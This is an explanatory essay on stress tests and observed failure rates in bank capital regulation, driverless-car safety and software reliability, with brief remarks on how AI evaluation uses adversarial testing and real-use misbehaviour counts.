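# Stress tests and observed failure rates in finance, engineering and drug safety, and what AI evaluation can learn from them

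## Two kinds of evidence about failure

A stress test is a test or calculation under conditions deliberately harsher than normal use. A base rate is how often a failure occurs per unit of ordinary use, such as per year, per patient or per conversation. Banks, engineers and drug regulators use stress tests to learn how something behaves in bad conditions, and base rates to learn how often it fails in ordinary use. Developers of AI models also collect both kinds of evidence, by searching for inputs that make a model misbehave and by counting how often it misbehaves with real users. Both methods tend to produce a percentage, and it is easy to mistake one percentage for the other.

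JPMorgan Chase, a US bank with $4.4 trillion in assets, has both an observed loss rate and a stress-test estimate. The bank reported that in 2025 it wrote off $9.8 billion of loans, net of recoveries. That was 0.74% of its loans, up from 0.68% in 2024 and 0.52% in 2023. In 2026 the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, calculated in its *Appendix A* that the bank would lose $96.9 billion, or 6.7% of loans, over nine quarters in an imagined severe recession. The bank would survive, with its common equity tier 1 ratio (roughly, shareholders' money as a share of assets weighted by risk) falling from 14.6% to a low of 12.6%, above the regulatory minimum of 4.5%.

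A loss of 6.7% over nine quarters is about 3% a year, four times the 2025 rate. This ratio is rough because the two sources measure loan balances a little differently. It also varies by type of loan, and credit card losses only about double, from 3.3% a year to 7%. The gap is at least as wide across the industry. Projected loan losses for the 32 banks in the Federal Reserve's *Results for Banks under the Severely Adverse Scenario* (2026) are 6.9% over the nine quarters. The actual loss rate for all US commercial banks was 0.55% a year in the second quarter of 2026, according to FRED's *Charge-Off Rate on All Loans, All Commercial Banks* (2026).

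The 0.74% was observed in 2025. The 6.7% applies only if the recession happens, and the Federal Reserve does not estimate how likely that is. In its notes, it calls the projections hypothetical and describes the economic outcome as "more adverse than expected". Because the two figures measure different things, it makes no sense to average them or ask which is right.

### Exposure, frequency and severity

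Exposure is how much of a stress a system meets, such as the concentration of a drug in the blood, the load on a beam, or the number of uses in which some condition arises. Frequency is the number of events divided by the amount of use, and the count alone can mislead. Waymo, the driverless taxi company, notes that as its fleet drives more miles, the number of collisions can rise while collisions per mile fall.

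Severity is how bad a failure is once it happens. (People also call a test or scenario "severe", but "harsh" is clearer for that.) For every million miles driven through June 2026, Waymo's cars had 0.67 crashes with a reported injury and 0.01 crashes with a serious injury or a death. The crash rate therefore depends on how bad a crash must be to count.

### How the two kinds of evidence fit together

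One identity links stress results to base rates:

overall failure rate = sum over conditions of (chance the condition arises) × (chance of failure given the condition)

Every use must fall under exactly one of the conditions. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers*, apply the identity to programs that sort inputs, such as images, into categories. They divide the possible inputs into small cells. For each cell they estimate the chance that the next input in real use falls there, and the chance that the program gets such an input wrong. Multiplying the two chances for each cell and adding up the results gives the chance of an error on the next input. The chances of an input falling in each cell make up what engineers call the operational profile. It describes the users and their surroundings, and a tester has to estimate it separately from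 anything about the program.

Some invented numbers show how much the profile matters. Suppose a product fails only under two conditions, one rare and one common.

| Condition | Chance it arises | Chance of failure when it does | Failures per million uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 1 in 100,000 | 40% | 4 |
| Common | 10% | 0.1% | 100 |

A tester who sets up each condition on purpose will see a failure rate of 40% in the rare condition and 0.1% in the common one, and will probably report the rare condition as the serious problem. In actual use, however, the common condition causes 25 times as many failures.

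A stress test measures only the chance of failure given the condition. Because the tester creates the condition, the result does not change with exposure. If a new group of customers raises the frequency of the rare condition to 1 in 1,000 uses, the condition will add 400 failures per million uses instead of 4, but the stress test will still show a 40% failure rate.

The same reasoning applies to the bank's figures. If a recession like the one in the Federal Reserve's scenario occurred in one year out of 25, its 3% annual loss would add 0.12 percentage points to the bank's long-run average loss rate. If it occurred in one year out of ten, it would add 0.3 points. Both frequencies are illustrative guesses, and the stress test provides no evidence about which is more accurate.

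Base rates also depend on exposure. Waymo compares its cars with human drivers, whose benchmark rate of serious-injury crashes is 0.10 per million miles in Phoenix and 0.39 in San Francisco. If a fleet shifted miles from Phoenix to San Francisco, its benchmark would rise even if nobody drove any worse. Waymo therefore adjusts its benchmarks for where in each city its cars drive.

Zhao and colleagues also use the identity to derive the variance of the final estimate, which weights uncertainty about a cell's exposure by the square of that cell's failure chance. Uncertainty about exposure therefore matters most in the cells where stress tests find the most failures. In the earlier example, if the tester does not know whether the rare condition arises in 1 of 100,000 uses or 1 of 10,000, it could contribute anywhere from 4 to 40 failures per million uses, and further stress testing will not narrow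 that range.

### Why a clean record says little about rare failures

Failure rates can be measured directly in ordinary use, because the failures seen there reflect both how often risky conditions arise and how likely failure is when they do. But measuring the rate of a rare failure this way requires a very large amount of use.

If a system's true failure rate is p, the chance that it runs n times without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. After such a run, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%, since any higher rate would make the run even less likely. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, so p ≈ 3/n when p is small. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to remember this rule, which they credit to the statistician Hanley and recommend for n above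 30. A surgeon who has performed 100 operations without a disaster can rule out a disaster rate above 3% with 95% confidence, but cannot rule out lower rates.

Bounding a failure rate at 1 in 100,000 therefore takes about 300,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the total needed rises to roughly 474,000. The rare condition in the table would occur only about three times in 300,000 uses, and there is a 30% chance that it would cause no failures.

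*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock of the research organization RAND, does this calculation for driverless cars. Human driving in the United States led to 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring the fleet's death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same hundred cars.

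Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, almost exactly the distance in the RAND calculation. Most of those miles came from carrying passengers, so the evidence arrived too late to inform the decision to start carrying them. Waymo uses the record to review how its cars have performed, and uses other methods to judge whether they are ready for the road.

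Inferences of this kind also assume that the system and its pattern of use do not change, as the reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini noted in an exchange that Jones (2025) quoted in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. Waymo has been adding cities and moving its software to new vehicles. How much of an old record still counts after such a change is a matter of judgment and cannot be calculated from 3/n.

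Another problem with the rule, as *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns, is that adding its bounds together gives too high a total. If none of ten distinct types of failure has occurred in 300,000 uses, the rule bounds the rate of each at 1 in 100,000, and the ten bounds sum to 1 in 10,000. But because no failure of any type occurred, the rule also bounds the combined rate at 1 in 100,000. Using a cautious bound for every condition in the identity therefore gives a total far more pessimistic than the evidence warrants.

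*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* goes further and argues that it is "better to be candid than conservative". In this view, the analyst should express what is already known about the failure as a probability distribution, update it with the failure-free record, and use the whole updated distribution in later decisions. Stress tests could supply such prior knowledge, and Zhao and colleagues present their method partly as a way to do this. But with few trials and no failures, the estimate depends heavily on the prior, so an overly optimistic prior will make the estimate too optimistic as well.

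### Three uses of a stress result

People use stress test results to find weaknesses, set safety margins and estimate failure rates. These uses need very different amounts of supporting evidence.

Finding weaknesses requires the least evidence. In the worked example, a tester who sets up the rare condition should see a failure within two or three attempts, whereas ordinary use would produce one every 250,000 uses on average. *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) calls this debug testing, which includes stress testing. It contrasts this with operational testing, in which the tester feeds a program the mix of inputs expected in service and waits for failures. According to the paper, debug testing gives no technically defensible estimate of the resulting reliability.

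Debug testing may not even be the better way to improve a product. Frankl and colleagues compared the two approaches by how reliable the program was after the testers had fixed everything they found, and neither was better in every case. A method that is very good at exposing failures can leave a less reliable program if those failures hardly ever occur in service. In the example, removing the rare failure entirely lowers the total from 104 per million to 100, while halving the common one lowers it to 54. Some developers had concluded that debug testing was a waste of effort and dropped it. Others, including people who write flight-control software, found the idea alarming.

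Part of that disagreement is about severity, which Frankl and colleagues deliberately ignore by ranking bugs only by how much they add to the failure rate. If one rare failure does as much harm as a thousand common ones, the rare condition causes 4,000 units of harm per million uses, compared with 100 from the common failures, and is worth looking for.

To set a safety margin, the tester picks a stress beyond what the system should ever meet and requires the system to withstand it. Bank supervisors do something similar when they base part of a bank's required capital on its projected losses. The calculation doesn't require a probability, but someone must still judge how harsh the stress should be. Anyone using this method also assumes that whatever holds under a harsh stress will hold under a milder one. That assumption is reasonable for a beam under a steady load but much less so for a classifier,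 which can label a difficult picture correctly and then fail on a slightly altered copy of an easy one.

Estimating a failure rate from a stress test result requires a model that relates test conditions to conditions in use. The model must include the exposure figures missing from the test. Analysts must also justify the assumption that a condition produces failures as often in the laboratory as in the field. Finally, the model must account for untested conditions, because the identity sums over all conditions.

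Zhao and colleagues built such a model. They estimate exposure from an existing dataset, assuming that the data are a random sample of real use. They concede that this assumption may fail in practice, because developers usually collect training data with all categories evenly represented. Their main demonstration uses points on a flat square divided into 62,500 cells. Images have far more dimensions, and Zhao and colleagues list scale and the shortage of labelled data as unsolved problems. They also give an example of a perfect stress-test result that doesn't measure the failure rate. A classifier that answers "dog" to every picture is perfectly robust, because tampering with a picture never changes its answer, but it is wrong about every picture that doesn't show a dog.

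### Four questions for each field

How a field handles the two kinds of evidence comes out in its answers to four questions:

- What does the tester put under stress?
- Who chooses the stress?
- What does the result decide?
- Does anyone check the result against later experience?

The Federal Reserve's stress test of JPMorgan Chase covers the bank's income, loans and trading positions. The Federal Reserve supplies the scenarios and selects the models, and the banks supply the data, according to its *Background* (2026). The result normally helps to set a capital buffer on top of the 4.5% minimum, but *All 32 US banks pass Fed stress test* (The Asian Banker, 2026) reports that the Federal Reserve has frozen the buffers until 2027. The projections are hard to check, because a loss rate of 0.74% in a calm year can neither confirm nor refute a projection for a recession that did not happen.

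## Expected and unexpected loan losses in bank capital rules

Bank capital rules use an estimate of the loan loss that a bank should exceed in only one year out of a thousand. The Federal Reserve's recession losses, by contrast, have no probability attached. The estimate comes from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of supervisors from many countries whose standards national authorities turn into law. Under the Committee's internal ratings-based approach, which dates from 2004, a bank with its supervisor's approval estimates how risky its borrowers are and enters the estimates in a formula. The calculation starts from a base rate, the average share of borrowers who default in a year, and ends with the one-in-a-thousand-year loss.

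Some borrowers default every year, and a bank can forecast the average cost:

expected loss = probability of default × loss given default × exposure at default

The probability of default is the average share of borrowers with a given credit rating who default within a year. Loss given default is the percentage of the debt that the bank fails to recover. Exposure at default is the amount the borrower owes at that point, including money it will probably draw before defaulting. (Here "exposure" simply means a sum of money.)

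Banks treat expected loss as a running cost, which they cover by charging for it in their interest rates and setting aside provisions, which are deductions from profit for losses they anticipate. In some years losses run far above the average. The Committee explains in *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005) that the market will not support interest rates high enough to pay for all of these losses, so capital, mostly shareholders' money, has to cover the rest. Holding enough capital to survive the loss of every loan would be wasteful, so the Committee set a cut-off at the loss that a bank has a 0.1% chance of exceeding in a year. Unexpected loss is the gap between expected loss and that cut-off. The name is slightly misleading, because banks do expect such losses now and then but can't predict when they will happen or how large they will be.

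### From an average year to a very bad one

A $1 million loan to a large company might have a 1% probability of default, a 45% loss given default and 2.5 years to run. Its expected loss is then 1% × 45% × $1 million = $4,500, or 0.45% of the loan. Calculating the unexpected loss takes several more steps.

The first step uses a model that the economist Robert Merton published in 1974. In it, a company defaults if its assets at the end of the year are worth less than it owes, and the change in their value follows a normal distribution (the bell curve). On a scale with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the worst 1% of changes lie below −2.33, so this is the default threshold for a company with a 1% probability of default. The bank calculates the threshold from the default probability, without anyone examining the company's actual assets.

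Oldrich Vasicek later extended the model from one company to a whole portfolio. Each company's change in asset value now has two parts, one that depends on the economy and is the same for every borrower, and one that reflects the company's own luck:

change in asset value = √R × (shared factor) + √(1 − R) × (company's own factor)

R is the asset correlation, which measures how closely companies' fortunes move together. The Committee's rules set it at 0.193 for this loan. Now suppose the shared factor takes a value so bad that only one year in a thousand is worse, which is −3.09. After multiplication by √0.193, it lowers every company's asset value by 1.36. A company then needs only moderately bad luck of its own, anything below −1.08, to fall under the threshold, and the chance of that is 14.0%. In symbols, where N is the cumulative normal distribution, G is its inverse and PD is the average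 probability of default:

conditional probability of default = N( [G(PD) + √R × G(0.999)] / √(1 − R) )

For a bank with 1,000 borrowers like this one, the model implies an average of ten defaults a year, and 140 in a one-in-a-thousand bad year. The median is only about five, because a few very bad years raise the average. A bank that estimates its default probabilities from a run of ordinary years will therefore tend to set them too low.

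The next input is the loss given default. Collateral may lose value in a recession, so banks have to supply a "downturn" figure wherever they would expect to recover less in bad times. The Basel Committee considered a standard formula for converting average losses into downturn losses, as it has for default probabilities, but decided that banks' methods were still changing too much. Taking 45% as the downturn figure, the loss on the loan in the very bad year is 14.0% × 45% = 6.31%. This total includes the expected loss, which provisions and pricing should already cover, so the bank subtracts 0.45% and is left with 5.86%. (Earlier drafts of the rules had made banks hold capital against both parts, with credit for provisions.)

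The last step is an adjustment for maturity. A longer loan gives the borrower's credit rating more time to slip, which lowers the loan's value even if the borrower never defaults. The adjustment is larger for safe borrowers, which have further to fall. For this loan it multiplies the requirement by 1.26, and for a one-year loan it would be exactly 1. The whole calculation is:

capital requirement = (14.0% × 45% − 1% × 45%) × 1.26 = 7.39%

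The bank must therefore hold about $73,900 of capital against a loan with an expected loss of $4,500. Regulators usually express the result as a risk weight, the capital requirement multiplied by 12.5 (the reciprocal of the 8% minimum capital ratio). *Illustrative IRB Risk Weights* (2019), an annex to the Basel II rules, gives 92.32% for this loan. The Saudi central bank's *Illustrative Risk Weights* (2022) follows newer rules and assumes a loss given default of 40%. The capital requirement is proportional to the loss given default, so the risk weight there is 82.06% for an otherwise identical loan.

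### Why the model has one shared factor

Real borrowers share more than one source of risk. A shipping company and a chain of restaurants may do badly in different years, so a bank that lends to both is safer than one that lends only to restaurants. The Committee deliberately left this out because it wanted the capital for a loan to depend only on that loan, not on the rest of the bank's portfolio, which would have been too complex for most banks and supervisors to take into account. Michael Gordy, an economist at the Federal Reserve, showed in 2003 that essentially only models with a single shared factor allow this, and only if the portfolio consists of very many small loans. Companies' individual luck then averages out, and only the economy matters. Because every loan is tested against the same bad economy, a bank can calculate the requirement for each loan separately and add them up.

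The drawback is that the formula ignores a bank's actual concentrations. A bank that has lent heavily to one industry or to a few large borrowers faces the same capital requirement for a given loan as a well-diversified bank. The Committee expects supervisors to address this problem bank by bank.

The capital requirement in this model depends heavily on the correlation. The following loans all have a 1% probability of default and a 45% loss given default, so they have the same expected loss.

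| Type of loan | Correlation | Default rate in the very bad year | Capital requirement | Risk weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large company, 2.5 years | 0.193 | 14.0% | 7.39% | 92.32% |
| Home mortgage | 0.15 | 11.0% | 4.51% | 56.40% |
| Credit card and similar | 0.04 | 4.1% | 1.38% | 17.22% |

The corporate loan needs more than five times as much capital as the credit card debt, although both lose the same amount on average. Part of the difference comes from the maturity adjustment, which retail loans don't have, but most of it comes from the correlation. Cardholders tend to default for reasons of their own, such as illness or divorce, whereas large companies tend to get into trouble together, which an average loss rate doesn't show.

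For companies, the correlation runs from 0.24 for the safest borrowers down to 0.12 for the riskiest, and is lower for small firms. The Committee derived these values from default records held by supervisors in the G10 countries, though it concedes that the evidence on firm size is not completely conclusive. The Basel Committee's current *IRB approach* also raises the correlation by a quarter for loans to financial firms with at least $100 billion in assets and to unregulated financial firms of any size.

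### When provisions and expected loss differ

Capital covers only unexpected losses, so the scheme fails if a bank has not provided for the expected ones. Banks must therefore add up the expected losses on all their loans under this approach and compare the total with their provisions.

Suppose a bank has made 1,000 loans like the one above, worth $1 billion in all. Its expected loss is $4.5 million. If its provisions are $3 million, it must deduct the $1.5 million shortfall from its common equity tier 1, the highest grade of capital. The Basel Committee's *Regulatory adjustments* prohibits the bank from reducing the deduction by the tax it would save by raising its provisions.

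If the bank has instead provided $12 million, it has $7.5 million more than it needs. It may count some of the excess as tier 2 capital, a lower grade meant to absorb losses after a bank has failed. The Basel Committee's *Definition of eligible capital* limits this amount to 0.6% of risk-weighted assets under the approach, which is about $5.5 million for this bank. The remaining $2 million adds nothing to its regulatory capital. Under the Committee's rules on provisions, the supervisor must consider whether the bank's expected loss fully reflects market conditions before allowing any of the excess to count. A large excess could mean that the bank's estimates of default probability are too low.

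The two totals would differ even at a bank that estimated everything correctly, because the regulatory figure covers one year of losses, while accounting provisions can cover a loan's remaining life. Under the international accounting standard IFRS 9, a bank provides for one year of losses on a healthy loan, but for lifetime losses once the borrower's credit has deteriorated significantly. US accounting rules require lifetime provisions from the start. With a 1% chance of default each year and a 45% loss on default, the lifetime figure for the 2.5-year loan would be about 1.1%, more than twice the regulatory 0.45%.

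Accounting provisions also follow current conditions and forecasts, so they tend to rise sharply when a recession approaches. The regulatory default probability is an average for normal business conditions and should move much less. The regulatory expected loss multiplies this average by a downturn loss rate, and the Basel Committee acknowledges that the result is generally higher than a statistical expected loss. The Committee also sets a minimum default probability of 0.05% for all borrowers except governments and similar borrowers, which raises the expected loss further for very safe borrowers.

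### Checking a one-in-a-thousand-year loss

Suppose a bank has 30 years of loan records and its annual losses never exceeded the model's 99.9% level. If the model is right, the chance of such a record is 97%. If losses actually exceed that level ten times as often, or one year in 100, the chance is still 74%. The record is therefore only weak evidence for one rate over the other. By the 3/n rule, confirming the 99.9% level would take about 3,000 years without a loss above it.

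Before the Committee wrote the rules, its task force surveyed 20 large banks in ten countries for *Credit Risk Modelling* (1999) and concluded that validating credit models was "fundamentally more difficult" than validating models of trading losses. Testing credit models to a comparable statistical standard would need "an impractical number of years of data". The task force was also unsure whether anyone could estimate such extreme losses with reasonable accuracy.

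When the Basel Committee went ahead five years later, it did not let banks use their own portfolio models to set capital. Banks estimate default probabilities and, with further permission, loss given default and exposure, while the Committee fixes the correlation and the 99.9% level. So banks estimate the inputs that can be tested, at least in part, against experience. A bank can compare its predicted default rates with the defaults that followed, and the Committee's disclosure rules include a template for publishing the comparison.

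The inputs that the Committee fixed are harder to test. It set the correlations for consumer loans and mortgages by looking for values that would reproduce the capital levels already calculated by large banks' own models, and for values that would match the year-to-year spread of losses in supervisors' records. The first method carries over any errors in the banks' models. The second uses real losses, but mostly from ordinary years, and relies on the bell curve to extrapolate to a year nobody has seen. If severe recessions hit borrowers together more often than the bell curve predicts, the capital requirement is too low, and the available data would probably not show it.

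The Basel Committee writes that it chose a level as high as 99.9% partly to protect against errors in banks' estimates and other uncertainties in the model. It also required banks to run separate stress tests on their loans. A bank that meets the requirement exactly holds a lot of capital, but nobody has shown that its chance of failing in a given year is 0.1%.

Trading losses are much easier to check, because a bank gets a new result every day. For each day, its model estimates a loss threshold that the bank should exceed only 1% of the time. The bank compares this threshold with its actual result and with the result it would have had if it had left the previous evening's positions unchanged. It counts the days on which each loss exceeded the threshold and uses the higher count. Comparing forecasts with outcomes in this way is called backtesting. Over 250 trading days, an accurate model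 should produce about 2.5 exceedances.

Under the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, up to four exceedances put a bank in the green zone, five to nine in the amber zone, and ten or more in the red zone. The bank multiplies its modelled capital requirement by 1.5 in the green zone, by 1.70 to 1.92 in the amber zone and by 2 in the red zone. In the red zone, the supervisor may also forbid the bank to use the model. Individual trading desks face a similar test, and a desk with more than 12 exceedances in a year must switch to a standard formula.

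Even with 250 observations, a backtest can easily misjudge a model. The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* calculates that an accurate model has a 10.8% chance of five or more exceedances. A model whose losses exceed the limit on 2% of days, twice the intended rate, has a 43.9% chance of staying in the green zone. At 3% of days, the chance falls to 12.8%. Because no single cut-off reliably separates accurate models from inaccurate ones, the Committee created the amber zone, in which a bank can present more evidence about its model. These calculations assume the days are independent, which is doubtful in a crisis, when bad days tend to cluster.

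The daily test also does not directly check the loss estimates that determine trading capital, which cover longer periods. The Committee thought that comparing estimated and actual results over those periods would probably not be meaningful, because banks change their positions so much over several days. A model that passes has done well on moderately bad days, but using it for a market crash requires some extrapolation.

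In 2026, US regulators proposed ending the use of internal models for credit risk at the largest banks and replacing them with standardized requirements (Holland & Knight, 2026). Banks could still use internal models for trading risk, but only with supervisory approval and only for trading desks whose models are robust enough (Simpson Thacher, *Basel III Endgame Evolution*, 2026). The European Union is keeping internal models for both kinds of risk. The ECB, which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, notes in its guide to internal models (2026) that EU law still requires it to permit them for credit risk when a bank meets the conditions.

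## Supervisory stress tests of banks

For its annual stress test, the Federal Reserve specifies a hypothetical recession, with figures such as an unemployment rate and a fall in house prices, and calculates what each large bank would lose and earn in it. A stress loss is the loss projected under one such scenario. The Basel formula instead represents a very bad year as a point far along a bell curve.

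The US stress test began as an emergency measure in early 2009, when investors could not tell how much the big banks stood to lose on mortgages and assumed the worst. The Treasury and the bank regulators tested 19 large financial firms against a recession deeper than forecasters expected, and required ten of them to raise $75 billion in all. Nine raised their share from private investors within the six-month deadline. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor who was at the Treasury then, recounts this history in a speech, *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (Barr, 2025), and thinks the test worked partly because the government stood ready to put in public money. Congress made the tests a regular requirement in 2010.

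### From a scenario to a capital requirement

The process starts with the scenario. For 2026 it is a severe global recession with extra stress in property and corporate debt markets. The Federal Reserve compares its main figures with those of the year before:

| | 2025 scenario | 2026 scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | up 5.9 points to 10% | up 5.5 points to 10% |
| Economic output | down 7.8% | down 4.6% |
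| House prices | down 33% | down 30% |
| Commercial property prices | down 30% | down 39% |
| Share prices | down 50% | down 58% |
| 10-year Treasury yield | down 3.3 points to 1.0% | down 1.8 points to 2.3% |

The 2026 scenario would probably be harder than the 2025 one for a bank that lends mainly against offices, but it might be easier for a bank that holds mostly home mortgages, so neither is clearly harsher overall. Unemployment reaches 10% in both because the Federal Reserve's design rules set that as the lowest permitted peak. When actual unemployment is low, it has to rise further to reach 10%, so the test is harder in good times. The rule is meant to offset a weakness of the models, which can underestimate defaults in a downturn because borrowers look safe in a boom.

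Next, the banks report their loans, securities and trading positions. The Federal Reserve enters these data and the scenario into models that it has developed or selected, so a bank cannot choose a model that makes it look stronger. For ten banks with large trading, processing or custody businesses, the test adds a sudden market crash, the default of the bank's largest trading counterparty, or both.

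The models then project losses and revenue over nine quarters. For the 32 banks in the June 2026 results, the sums add up as follows:

| | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Revenue after running costs | 719.0 |
| Provisions for loan losses | −634.7 |
| Trading and counterparty losses | −37.1 |
| Credit losses on securities | −6.5 |
| Other losses | −39.5 |
| Profit before tax | 1.2 |

The published total of about $708 billion in losses is slightly lower than the sum of the four loss lines because it includes the $625 billion of loans that go bad rather than the provisions. As a group, the banks roughly break even, although 17 of the 32 lose money.

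The requirement depends on the lowest capital ratio reached during the test. The banks' combined common equity tier 1 ratio falls from 12.8% at the end of 2025 to 11.2%, then recovers to 12.7% by early 2028. The 1.6-point fall is about $200 billion of capital, so revenue covers most of the $708 billion. Individual banks vary widely. First Citizens drops from 11.2% to 6.7%, the lowest of the group but still above the 4.5% minimum, while the ratio of Charles Schwab, a broker, never falls below its starting point.

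Each bank's own fall then sets its stress capital buffer. The Levy Economics Institute's *Smoothing the Stress Test* (2026) gives the formula:

stress capital buffer = the larger of (maximum projected fall in the ratio + four quarters of dividends) and 2.5%

The dividends, like the ratio, are expressed as a percentage of risk-weighted assets. In the 2026 test, Wells Fargo's ratio falls by 1.4 points. Adding a year's dividends of, say, 0.8% would give 2.2%, so the 2.5% floor would apply. Goldman Sachs's ratio falls by 2.9 points, which exceeds the floor even without dividends. The median fall is 1.8 points, and a bank with that fall is at the floor unless its dividends exceed 0.7%.

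The buffer is added to the 4.5% minimum, and eight banks of global importance must also meet a capital surcharge. A bank whose ratio falls into the buffer can stay open but faces limits on dividends, share buybacks and bonuses.

### A loss with no probability attached

The $625 billion stress loss includes losses on loans that would have gone bad in an ordinary year, so adding the expected loss would count those losses twice. The stress scenario has no stated probability, so adding the unexpected loss, which does have one, would give a total that corresponds to no particular probability.

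The Basel model can be used to estimate how likely the projected losses are, but the answer depends heavily on the model's inputs. The 2026 stress test projects losses of roughly 3% of loans a year. For a portfolio of the corporate loans in the previous section, with a 1% default probability and a 45% loss given default, the formula implies a loss that large about once in 77 years if the asset correlation is 0.193, and about once in 250 years if it is 0.12. The stress test cannot show which estimate is closer. The probability would also vary between each year's scenarios, because the jump in unemployment changes with the state of the economy.

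The capital rules add the buffer to the 4.5% minimum, which makes sense because the two amounts do not cover the same losses. The minimum is the capital that should be left at the worst point of the recession.

### Projected losses beside actual ones

Projected loss rates differ greatly by type of loan. The last column shows a rough yearly rate, which is the nine-quarter rate divided by 2.25.

| Type of loan | Projected loss, billions of dollars | Over nine quarters | Per year |
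|---|---|---|---|
| Credit cards | 203.0 | 17.1% | 7.6% |
| Loans to businesses | 158.2 | 9.0% | 4.0% |
| Commercial property | 76.5 | 8.8% | 3.9% |
| Other consumer loans | 54.1 | 7.3% | 3.2% |
| Home mortgages (first lien) | 22.5 | 1.5% | 0.7% |
| All loans, including others | 624.9 | 6.9% | 3.1% |

The projected loss rate for all loans is more than five times the 0.55% a year that US commercial banks were losing in mid-2026. The multiple is much smaller for credit cards, only about two at JPMorgan Chase. It is larger for mortgages, because banks have recently written off well under 0.1% of their home loans a year, and even a 0.7% loss rate would be at least a sevenfold rise. A single multiplier therefore cannot convert ordinary loss rates into stress losses for every type of loan. The Basel correlations are lowest for credit cards, which is consistent with this pattern.

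After the 2008 crisis, loan losses in the FRED series peaked at an annual rate of about 3%. The 2026 projection is therefore like the worst months of that period lasting more than two years.

### Why the 2026 results left requirements unchanged

In February 2026, the Federal Reserve's board voted to keep each bank's existing buffer until 2027, instead of setting a new one from the 2026 results as it normally would. The existing buffers took effect on October 1, 2025, after the 2025 test. The board had opened its models to public comment in October 2025, and it used largely unchanged models for the 2026 test while it reviewed the comments. Michelle Bowman, the vice chair for supervision, said that waiting would let the board "correct any deficiencies in our supervisory models", according to regreport.info's *Fed keeps current stress capital buffer for 2026 round of tests* (2026).

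Barr voted against the freeze. In *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test* (Barr, 2026), he called the frozen buffers outdated and wanted new ones that reflected the banks' most recent risks. Those risks had changed because the banks' loans grew by around 10% in 2025, mostly in credit cards and wholesale lending.

The freeze may have kept some banks' buffers higher than a new calculation would have. *DFAST averaging reform would hit 75% of tested banks* reports that for 16 of the 22 banks tested in both 2025 and 2026, averaging the two years would have produced a larger fall in capital than using the 2026 results alone, which means that these banks did better in 2026.

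In the 2024 test, projected losses of nearly $685 billion lowered the banks' combined capital ratio by 2.8 points. In 2026, projected losses were larger, at $708 billion, but the ratio fell by only 1.6 points. The two tests covered slightly different groups of banks, but the ratio fell less in 2026 mainly because the models projected much more revenue, helped by higher interest rates. A bank's buffer can therefore shrink even when its projected loan losses grow.

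### Showing banks the test in advance

In December 2024, bank trade associations sued the Federal Reserve to make it disclose its models and scenarios for public comment. They argue that the test has the force of law because it sets binding capital requirements. SIFMA (2026), which represents securities firms, maintains in a letter with other trade groups that both the Administrative Procedure Act and the constitutional right to due process therefore require the Federal Reserve to publish the models and scenarios and invite comment on them.

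Bowman agreed with much of the banks' complaint. The ABA Banking Journal (2025) quotes her as saying that the program had always had "limited transparency, unreasonable year-over-year volatility" and no meaningful way to appeal. She was right about the volatility. The combined fall in capital was 2.8 points in the 2024 test and 1.8 points a year later, and banks have to plan lending and dividends around such changes. She and the banks also expect disclosure to make the models more accurate, because outsiders can find mistakes. Without disclosure, a bank has little chance of showing that the Federal Reserve calculated its requirement wrongly.

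Barr's main objection to full disclosure is that banks would game the test, and he compares it to handing out exam questions in advance. His example is from the late 2010s, when some banks bought short-term "macro hedges", contracts that would pay out in a deep recession much like the one in the scenario. The hedges were cheap because investors thought such a recession very unlikely, but they cut some banks' projected capital losses by billions of dollars. Barr says that in a real downturn the banks would have had to keep renewing them at prohibitive prices. Supervisors eventually dealt with the problem, which shows that they can catch at least some gaming. But these banks gamed the test without having the full models, so it is reasonable to expect more gaming once banks have them.

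The Federal Reserve published its proposed scenario for the 2026 stress test in October 2025 and took the banks' capital ratios at the end of December as the starting point. A bank that wanted to look safer therefore had about two months to rearrange its balance sheet. It is not known whether any bank did so. The Federal Reserve's *Review of Comments on Proposed 2026 Stress Test Scenarios* records five public comments on the proposal.

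Barr also fears that the test will stagnate. In *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (Barr, 2025), he argues that yearly rounds of comment would slow changes to the models while banks kept inventing new products. He also expects banks to object to whatever raises their requirements but not to mention risks that the models underestimate, so each round could weaken the test a little more.

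Barr believes the result would be false comfort. Banks might put less effort into their own risk management, hold less capital above the requirement, and crowd into the assets for which the published models project the smallest losses. The test already leaves out the contagion that would follow if several large banks got into trouble together, and Barr thinks cautious modelling should make up for such gaps. By his account, the credit, market and operational risk models proposed in 2025 would have raised projected capital ratios in the 2024 and 2025 tests by about one percentage point, equivalent to roughly $115 billion of capital. That is more than half of the 1.8-point fall in the 2025 test. The Federal Reserve expected changes to its revenue model to offset most of this increase, but Barr doubts that the offset will last, partly because the new revenue model relies on the banks' own estimates.

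Most of Barr's warnings are predictions that cannot be tested yet. He and the banks are partly talking about different things, because the Federal Reserve has used the stress test as both a capital rule and an inspection since 2020, when it created the stress capital buffer. Banks that must obey a capital rule have a good claim to know it in advance and to challenge it, but an inspection works better when banks do not know exactly what inspectors will look for.

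Barr would again separate the stress test from the capital buffers. A fixed regulation would set the buffers at 2.5% for most banks and higher for those with large trading businesses. The stress test would become a tool for supervisors, who could run several scenarios and change them freely. Because its results would no longer determine a capital requirement, there would no longer be a legal case for publishing the models. He admits that capital would then fit each bank's particular risks less closely. He would let the board impose individual requirements in exceptional cases.

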